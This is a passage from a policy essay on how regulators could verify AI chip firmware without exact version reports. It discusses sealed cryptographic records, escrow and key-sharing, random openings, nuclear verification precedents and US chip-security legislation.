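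Random openings gradually reduce secrecy. After one round on the invented fleet, about 90 of the 300 records would show build C, and the regulator could estimate that build's share of the fleet to within about five percentage points. Within a year, daily rounds would expose two-thirds of the chips at least once, while monthly rounds would expose about 3.5%, so monthly rounds seem a reasonable compromise.

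Chips that the operator never declared have no records to open. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes the more general point that chip monitoring works only as well as its coverage of the relevant chips.

### The escrow proposed for nuclear declarations

Nuclear arms control has produced a detailed design for sealed declarations. *Cryptographic Escrow of Nuclear Warhead Inventories for Early Commitment and Non-intrusive Verification* (Glaser and Philippe, 2017) explored the idea for warhead stockpiles, and *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applied it to North Korea. The United States wanted a complete list of nuclear sites at the start of talks, but North Korea had reason to fear that the list would become a set of targets if the talks failed. Under the proposal, North Korea would commit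 cryptographically to the whole list at the start and reveal it one site at a time.

Philippe and colleagues lay a grid over North Korea with points one minute of latitude and longitude apart. This gives $420 \times 360 = 151{,}200$ points, and an 18-bit number identifies each point's position in a hash tree. North Korea probably has only 100 to 200 sites to declare, but every point has a commitment, so the tree doesn't reveal the number of sites. If the United States suspected an undeclared site, it could name the coordinates, and North Korea could open that position to show whether it had declared the site. If it hadn't, a special inspection would follow.

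Each record includes a random number from each side. North Korea's number acts as the salt, and the inspectors' number proves that North Korea made the commitment after receiving it, as a nonce does in attestation. The records can also be opened one layer at a time. The first layer gives the type of site, its location and its status, along with a hash of the second layer, which lists the warheads, missiles and nuclear material there. A chip's record could similarly disclose the security version number first, and the exact measurements only if the dispute required them. The second layer would need its own salt, because anyone who had opened the first could otherwise guess the build from its hash.

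The escrow can't show that a declaration is true, so inspectors would have to visit each site and compare it with the record. Philippe and colleagues think random selection would give the United States more confidence, but expect that North Korea might prefer to start with sites that are already known or less sensitive. A chip regulator should be wary of a similar request from an operator, because records the operator chose would reveal little about the rest.

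*Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (Perry and Zhukov, 2025) later combined commitments with short zero-knowledge proofs in a "Warhead Passport", meant to show compliance with treaty limits while keeping sensitive data confidential.

### Proposals to commit AI chip records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the closest proposal for AI chips, which seals a record of the chip's work rather than its firmware. Firmware interrupts the chip at random times, on average once every ten days in the worked example. It copies the part of the neural network in the chip's memory to the owner's storage and computes a hash of the copy. The chip either keeps the hash in protected memory or signs it and sends it to a server that the inspector trusts, in which case it can't resume work until the server acknowledges receipt. The inspector can later demand the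 data that matches the hash.

Shavit's hashes need no salt. Even a small part of a neural network has far more than $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$ possible values, so nobody could find the right one by guessing.

Shavit also calculates how many chips an inspector would have to check. If an owner had 100,000 H100s and training runs were limited to about $10^{25}$ operations, an inspector who checked roughly 770 chips a year would have a 90% chance of catching a run of twice the limit. If the limit were lowered to the amount of computing used to train GPT-3, a 2020 model, the inspector would have to check about 24,300 chips a year for the same chance, because a smaller run can use fewer chips.

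Someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can probably defeat its attestation, but Shavit expects most such attacks to leave damage that an inspector could find. An operator that had extracted a chip's key could sign a false sealed record of the chip's firmware, and the regulator would find nothing wrong when it opened the record. The regulator should therefore physically inspect a few of the chips whose records it opens.

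*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers chips that sign certificates describing their work, which an inspector can check later. An operator might delete an incriminating certificate, so the paper suggests that each chip securely count how many it has issued. The same method would work for firmware records. If a chip had signed 365 records and the operator produced 364, the regulator would know that one was missing.

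### Who should hold the secret

| Arrangement | Who can open a record | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The operator keeps the salts | Only the operator | It may refuse, or lose them |
| An escrow agent holds a decryption key | The agent, without the operator's help | One theft or one dishonest employee could expose the whole fleet's history |
| Several parties hold shares of the key | Any agreed number of them together | Openings take longer, and the holders could collude |

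For the second arrangement, the chip encrypts the salt and measurements under the agent's public key and signs the result, much as Kursawe and Stüble proposed. A group signature could also work, because a designated party can identify which configuration's key made the signature. Either way, anyone who holds a single secret can open every record. Cryptographers have designed escrow schemes that limit this danger by requiring the agent to do a long computation for each recovery, which makes it practical to open a few records but not all.

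Splitting the key is another way to limit the danger. Suppose that the key is 7 and any two of three parties should be able to recover it. A trusted program picks a random line that passes through 7 at zero, counting modulo 11:

$$f(x) = 7 + 4x \bmod 11$$

Suppose the key to the sealed records is $f(0)$, where $f$ is a straight line modulo 11. The operator holds the share $f(1) = 0$, the regulator holds $f(2) = 4$ and a court holds $f(3) = 8$. The operator and the court can together calculate the slope, $(8 - 0)/(3 - 1) = 4$, and then the key, $f(0) = 0 - 4$, which is 7 modulo 11. One share alone is consistent with all 11 possible keys. A real key would be far longer, and the holders can use threshold decryption to open a single record without ever putting the key together.

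With these three holders, the regulator can't open a record alone, but it can with the court's help if the operator refuses. The operator can also open a record with the court's help to clear its name if the regulator won't cooperate.

Inside one country, it is probably enough for the operator to keep the salts, since the regulator can punish a refusal to reveal them. Rival states have fewer ways to punish each other, so they have more reason to share a key.

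### Rules for opening

A regulator that could demand any number of openings could reconstruct the exact reports that the scheme was supposed to replace. One solution is to let the regulator open a fixed number of randomly chosen records each month without giving a reason, and to require a court's approval for any more. The operator should be free to open its own records to answer an accusation.

The regulator may not need to read the records. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states would jointly verify and use for private computations. A program there could open the records and report only whether each one matched a certified configuration. *OVIG*, by contrast, offers no privacy for the data once a dispute begins.

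The rules also have to cover how to treat a refusal to open a record. Shavit compares it to refusing a financial audit and would treat it as a sign of guilt. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear non-proliferation works similarly, and that an agreement can make non-cooperation itself a violation. The penalty for refusing should be at least as severe as that for running uncapped firmware, or a guilty operator would refuse.

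Lost salts are harder to judge. If disk failures had destroyed 1% of an honest operator's records, a round of 300 openings would include about three of them. Automatic penalties would be unfair, but if the regulator always accepted the excuse, a cheating operator would claim to have lost the records of its uncapped chips. Baker and colleagues suggest responding to ambiguous findings in steps, from a request for clarification to a focused investigation and, in extreme cases, a temporary shutdown. For a lost record, the regulator could open the same chip's records from the days before and after, and then inspect the chip.

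The chip could prevent most losses by deriving each salt from an internal secret and the nonce, so that it could recompute the salt on request. It could do this only while it still worked, and anyone who extracted the secret could read all of that chip's records.

### How long the records last

Baker and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive data, such as what users type into an AI model, for perhaps only a few days if nothing looks wrong. Firmware records should be kept much longer, because they are small and an old version number becomes less useful to an attacker once the operator has updated the chip. Disputes can also arise late. Volkswagen admitted in 2015 to cheating that began with model year 2009 cars, so a chip regulator might reasonably require operators to keep these records for seven years or more.

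Hash functions can weaken over such periods. In 2017, researchers produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, an older function. Such collisions threaten new commitments more than old ones, because a cheat would need to have both inputs ready when sealing the record. Falsifying an existing record is much harder, because the operator would have to find a second input that matches a fixed hash. Philippe and colleagues recommend combining several hash functions so that the commitment stays binding if any one of them remains secure. Each side could then choose a function it trusts. Encrypted records might also become readable with a future quantum computer unless the encryption is quantum-resistant.

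Someone might also steal a chip's signing key years later and forge old records. A dated root exposes such a forgery, because a record forged in 2029 won't match a root the operator published in 2027. *Mandato* (2026), a design for recording what AI agents do, links each record to the previous one and timestamps the roots of its hash trees. If an accredited provider supplies the timestamps, EU law presumes that the roots are intact, so an operator disputing one in a European court would probably have to produce evidence of tampering.

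## What a regulator gains and loses when exact versions are hidden

Sealed records let a regulator recover exact versions once a dispute has begun, but collecting the versions from the start would be simpler. Airlines do roughly this by recording the parts in each aircraft, so that when a part turns out to be faulty they can find the planes that have it. A regulator that gives up equivalent records for AI chips should get something in return.

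### Reasons to hide versions

Hiding versions protects operators from attackers. In the invented fleet, a thief who copied a database of exact reports would learn who operates the 30,000 chips on builds A and B, which have the lower SVN. One theft from the regulator would expose every operator at once. Attackers can often find a machine's version by probing it instead, but that takes time on each network and may set off an alarm.

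Version histories also reveal how an operator runs its business. If 15,000 chips switch to build E on the same night, they probably belong to one cluster. If a group of chips stays on an old build for months, it may be running a job too valuable to interrupt. A build that appears at only one company suggests the vendor made it for that customer. Hiding the version removes these clues, but daily property reports would still show how many chips the operator has and when each was offline.

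A third argument is that patches need no new rules. Regulators would have to amend a list of approved builds after every release, but a rule that specifies the 400 GB/s cap can stay as it is. This is a good reason to certify properties but a weak one for hiding versions, because a regulator could write its rule about the cap and still collect exact reports.

Secrecy probably matters most between rival states. Petrie and colleagues argue that major states won't restrict their own AI industries without credible assurance that competitors are doing the same. With current methods, that assurance would require so much transparency that it could compromise national security and speed the transfer of technology to rivals. A state that received exact firmware reports from a rival's data centres could pass them to its own hackers, who would find a yes or no answer much less useful.

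China already objects to one-sided American plans to monitor chips. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports China's reaction to three measures that US lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill. That reaction doesn't show what China would accept in a reciprocal agreement, but a full firmware inventory would presumably be harder to negotiate than a yes-or-no answer.

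### What the property leaves out

A property result answers one question about one moment. After an incident, a regulator will have others:

| Question | With exact reports | With the property alone |
|---|---|---|
| Which chips had a flaw before anyone knew about it? | Those that reported the flawed build | Unknown |
| For how long? | From the first report of that build to the last | Unknown |
| Does one customer run a special build? | Its hash appears at only one operator | Unknown if the translator accepts the build |
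| How quickly does the operator install patches? | The dates on which the hashes change | Unknown while both old and new builds pass |
| Did the certifier make a mistake? | The regulator can retest the builds in use, starting with the most common | The regulator can retest listed builds if the list is public, but can't tell how many chips run each |

Supporters of secrecy have partial answers to the last three. Petrie and colleagues suggest that their proposed guarantee processor could stop the chip from working unless its firmware is updated at regular intervals, such as every three months. The regulator would then know that every working chip had been updated within roughly that time, even without knowing which version it ran. However, whoever signs the updates could disable the chips by withholding one, and three months is a long time to leave a serious flaw unpatched.

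An employee might reveal a special build. Baker and colleagues recommend whistleblower programmes and staff interviews as checks that don't depend on the chips. They consider both relatively simple to introduce but are unsure how well they would work, because that depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. A secret build might need only a few engineers. A second laboratory can also check the certifier's work if it can get the firmware.

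The first two questions are harder to answer without a record of exact versions. The regulator doesn't need to keep that record itself, but if nobody does, the history can't be reconstructed later.

### A flaw in build C

Suppose the certifier approved build C on 1 March 2027. On 1 June, a researcher reports that a malformed command from the host computer can lift the cap until the next reset. The chip's measurements don't change, so its reports look normal.

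With exact reports, the regulator can search its database and identify the 30,000 affected chips that day. If the reports show only that each chip has the property, the regulator can't tell which of the 100,000 chips are affected. To inspect chips for signs of misuse, it would have to pick them at random, and only about 30% would be running build C, so examining 300 of those would take about 1,000 inspections. If the flaw were in build A, which only 10,000 chips run, examining 300 affected chips would take about 3,000 inspections.

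Withdrawing build C's certificate reveals some of what the regulator wants to know. If the withdrawal takes effect immediately, 30,000 chips fail their next report. Their identifiers show which chips they are, but chips that fail for other reasons would be mixed in.

A grace period hides which chips are affected. If the operator moves all 30,000 to build D within 30 days, every chip continues to pass and the regulator never learns which ones had the flaw. If it moves only 28,000, the regulator can identify the remaining 2,000 when the period ends. The regulator therefore learns least about operators that patch promptly. This is reasonable for enforcement but unhelpful for an investigation, because a prompt operator may have exploited the flaw before it became public.

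One solution is for the regulator to request one extra proof from every chip on the day of the announcement, against a list that omits build C. Failing would carry no penalty. This would identify the chips still running build C and give the operator time to patch them. It would work only if the operator had no advance warning, since the operator could otherwise switch builds before the request arrived.

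Even then, the regulator would learn nothing about the past. Suppose the 30,000 chips had all installed build C on 1 April, and another 5,000, now on build D, had run it throughout April. Daily exact reports would put the total exposure at

$$30{,}000 \times 61 + 5{,}000 \times 30 = 1{,}980{,}000 \text{ chip-days}$$

An immediate withdrawal on 1 June would identify the first group but not when it installed build C, and would miss the second group. The regulator could rule out only the time before 1 March, when the certificate didn't exist. Its upper limit would be $100{,}000 \times 92 = 9{,}200{,}000$ chip-days, more than four times the true figure. Exact reports would narrow down where and when to look, though they wouldn't show whether anyone had used the flaw.

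### Six ways to disclose versions

Disclosure doesn't have to be all or nothing. The table applies six arrangements to the same flaw.

| Arrangement | What the regulator knows about build C on 1 June | What it can learn about the past | What a thief finds in the regulator's files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact reports | Which 30,000 chips run it | The full history | The version on every chip |
| Property alone | Nothing | Almost nothing | Which chips pass |
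| Property with fleet totals | That 30,000 chips run it, but not which | How the total rose and fell | The number of chips on each build |
| Exact versions after 90 days | Nothing, since the latest disclosure is for 3 March | The full history, 90 days late | Versions from at least 90 days ago |
| Exact reports to a laboratory only | Whatever the laboratory is allowed to report | The full history, through the laboratory | Which chips pass |
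| Property with sealed records | Nothing until it opens some records | An estimate from a sample, or the full history with a court's approval | Which chips pass, and commitments that reveal nothing |

Fleet totals, which count the chips running each build, give the regulator a lot of information for a small loss of secrecy. If the number of chips on build C fell from 30,000 to 4,000 in two weeks, the regulator would know that the operator was patching quickly. A special build would appear as a small, unexplained total. The totals have to come from a translator that reads every report, because an operator could misstate them.

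However, daily totals can reveal which version a single chip is running. If one chip goes offline on Tuesday and the total for build C falls by one, that chip was probably running build C. The translator could prevent this by publishing weekly totals rounded to the nearest thousand, but rounding would also hide a special build on 40 chips. A sensible compromise might be to round the totals and separately report any build that the certifier has not listed.

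Delayed disclosure protects operators that patch within the delay. A chip still running build A after 90 days would appear in the files with a flaw that an attacker could use immediately. This gives operators a reason to patch, but delayed disclosure does not help the regulator in an emergency.

A laboratory could identify the 30,000 chips within hours, but a theft from the laboratory would be as harmful as one from the regulator. If the laboratory had also certified build C, it would be investigating its own mistake, so the regulator should choose a different laboratory. The regulator should also set a deadline for the laboratory to answer questions about a newly discovered flaw.

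Sealed records are slow to use in an emergency but useful for reconstructing the past. If the regulator opened the full histories of 1,000 randomly chosen chips, it could estimate how many chips in total had ever run build C to within about 3,000 of the true figure of 35,000. It would need to open more histories to identify the individual chips that had run it.

A domestic regulator would probably do best with fleet totals and sealed records. The totals show the scale of a problem immediately, and the records can establish which chips had it and for how long. A regulator with only a few operators and a well-protected database could reasonably collect exact reports instead. Rival states would probably have to start with the property and sealed records, and might add totals later.

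### What the proposals for hardware verification recommend

Most proposals for verifying AI hardware focus on protecting secrets about models, data and training runs. Companies have less commercial reason to hide a firmware version, because it is less valuable than a trained model. The proposals still differ on how much an inspector should learn.

Petrie and colleagues favour sharing as little information as possible. Ideally, a group of chips would report only that its use had complied with a given set of rules up to a given date. One of the colleagues, David Dalrymple, originally imagined devices that enforced the rules so reliably that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. The team concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least at first. Some rules can't be checked on a chip, and nobody could justify so much trust in a device before it had been widely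 used. They therefore accept occasional physical inspections, which require a register of owners and locations.

One proposed fallback for claims that a device can't check automatically is to let the inspecting side's representative read detailed records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember. The same method could work for a dispute over firmware versions, although a list of 30,000 chip identifiers would be hard to memorise.

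Petrie and colleagues want the operator's activities to stay private but the verification device to be open source. In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) require that outsiders can verify that the device works as expected, and they warn that this may be harder with modified firmware on a proprietary chip than with a dedicated processor. Their argument for minimal disclosure therefore doesn't transfer easily to today's GPUs. If a regulator can't inspect the code, hiding the version as well removes one of the few facts it could use to detect a mistake.

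CNAS wants exporters to be able to update the limits on chips they have sold. Exporters would then need to know which chips had received a new limit, which a property result with a numbered definition could show without revealing the exact build. Time may be the obstacle. According to Ansari, a CNAS team led by Onni Aarne estimated that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to fully develop such mechanisms, and that another four years would pass before enough chips had them.

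The governance team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, puts more weight on access. In 2024, its researchers Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart argued that physical inspections of data centres and other forms of access can often substitute for verification technology that doesn't exist yet. Ansari reports that Barnett and colleagues, also from MIRI, rate on-chip mechanisms at "low technological readiness" because no working prototypes exist. On this view, a state that can't yet offer a trustworthy yes-or-no answer should let inspectors see more.

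The Oxford verification report by Harack, Trager and colleagues proposes a compromise: a jointly verified data centre that could read exact versions and release only a conclusion. Baker and colleagues would also avoid relying on the chips alone. They describe six largely independent layers of verification. One layer is security features in the chips, for which they cite untrusted suppliers as a severe problem. If the other layers worked, a regulator could accept less detail from each chip.

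### American legislation and rules

US policy has so far focused on where chips are and who uses them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) reports that the committee approved the bill on 26 March. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) explains that exporters would have to adopt security mechanisms, which might be on-site audits, location trackers or legal attestations. An attestation here is a legal statement, so the chip itself might not have to report anything.

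The Chip Security Act's central requirement is "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted" (quoted in Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). A property result about location could answer this yes-or-no question. Under the March text, the government would also have to be told when a mechanism couldn't confirm that a chip had not been diverted, including when there was evidence of tampering. The government could keep a record of every exported chip's location and user, but wouldn't have to. Rehman would make the record compulsory because it could help verify a future treaty.

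The bill would require chips to have a basic mechanism within a year of enactment, but Rehman calculates that improved mechanisms might not be compulsory for about four years. The Congressional Budget Office expects the extra work to require ten full-time employees. An office of that size would find pass-or-fail results easier to handle than version histories, though software could do most of the searching through those histories.

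Industry has disagreed about whether chips can be tracked. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an interview with Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored a bill with chip-tracking requirements. Foster said NVIDIA's representatives had told him they could implement the bill's measures, but had put nothing in writing. NVIDIA's trade association had called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes location verification as a key proposal for strengthening export controls.

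By early December 2026, the Chip Security Act was close to passing as part of the defence bill. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee signalled support for a group of chip bills on 3 December. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), his was the last approval needed from a lawmaker to attach three of them, including the Chip Security Act, to the defence bill.

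In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a rule that aims to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions by using chips remotely in other countries (Dille, 2026, *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*). Martin (2026) reports in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* that the rule requires a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil.

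NVIDIA then announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its GPUs would have to use its monitoring service, Fleet Intelligence. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that the service covers more than 100,000 GPUs and that Commerce Department audits use its records of the GPUs' identity and location.

NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence* could also supply exact versions. Its integrity check returns only a pass or fail, but the release notes show that version 1.6 added each machine's firmware and driver versions to the inventory and made all the service's data available through a programming interface. NVIDIA says the software collects a description of each machine once, or when the description changes. If that description includes the firmware version, it could show when the operator installed each update.

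Stanciuc mentions only identity and location when discussing the audits, so the Commerce Department may not receive firmware versions. But if it obtained the full inventory, the US government would know the firmware, location and owner of many chips in foreign data centres. A foreign government worried about American hackers could reasonably object. The Commerce Department could reduce this concern by specifying which fields it collects and excluding versions unless it is investigating a particular flaw.

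### Warhead inspections with a red or green light

Nuclear inspectors have faced a similar choice between a full measurement and a yes-or-no answer. Radiation measurements can help show that a container holds a warhead, but detailed ones also reveal secrets about its design. From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) worked on a compromise under the Trilateral Initiative. A shielded instrument would measure a closed container, compare the results with agreed thresholds, and show only a green or red light. It would check, for instance, whether the container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was enough of it. The three parties developed the technology but never used it for inspections.

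The main difficulty is trusting the instrument. The host country doesn't want foreign electronics near a warhead, because they could record its secrets. The inspectors worry that an instrument supplied by the host has a hidden switch that turns on the green light. One solution is to build ten identical instruments and let the inspectors choose one to use and nine to dismantle. If the host had rigged one, there would be a 10% chance that the inspectors chose it for the measurement. If it had rigged two or more, the inspectors would always dismantle at least one of them.

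The inspectors would still have to recognise the tampering. To make this easier, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built a prototype device for warhead inspections around a 1970s processor. The processor has only a few thousand transistors, and its designers are very unlikely to have planned to sabotage an inspection decades later. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so examining one completely would be far harder.

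A chip that attests its own firmware is both the instrument and the object under inspection, so unlike a warhead, it may be able to influence the instrument's electronics. Petrie and colleagues suggest taking apart samples of the hardware to check that they match the manufacturer's designs. Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim to make tampering evident, as IAEA verification does, rather than try to make it impossible.

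A green light can also be accurate but misleading. A plain lump of weapons-grade plutonium could pass all three checks without being part of a warhead. Similarly, a chip could satisfy the invented cap on direct links while exchanging large amounts of data over PCIe. Chips do have one advantage, because a sealed record preserves the detailed measurements in case someone later disputes the result, whereas a shielded instrument is normally designed to erase them.

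### If AI finds flaws faster

AI models that search for flaws make exact versions more useful to both attackers and regulators. Anthropic, which uses its models for this kind of search, reported an old flaw in EDK II server firmware in 2026. Before the flaw was fixed, a list of exact versions would probably have been of little use to an attacker, because so many versions had it. Once a fix existed, an attacker could have used the list to find machines that still lacked it. Such fixes can take months to reach every machine, and AI can probably help attackers work out what a patch changed by comparing old and new firmware. Keeping versions secret from outsiders is therefore especially valuable during those months.

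Hiding exact versions from the regulator becomes a bigger drawback as it needs to find affected chips more often. If researchers discovered six serious flaws a year and each withdrawal had a 30-day grace period, the regulator could spend up to 180 days a year accepting chips that it knew might be flawed, without knowing which ones. Immediate withdrawals would reveal the chips' versions anyway. Withdrawing the certificates for builds A to D one at a time could reveal which build was running on up to 85,000 of the fleet's 100,000 chips.

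It therefore seems best to hide exact versions from the public and rival states, but ensure someone can search them on the day of an announcement. Petrie and colleagues suggest that an AI agent could one day read confidential records for an inspector and release only its conclusion. For a question such as "which chips run build C?", an ordinary database query inside a trusted execution environment would do the same job and be much easier for both sides to check.
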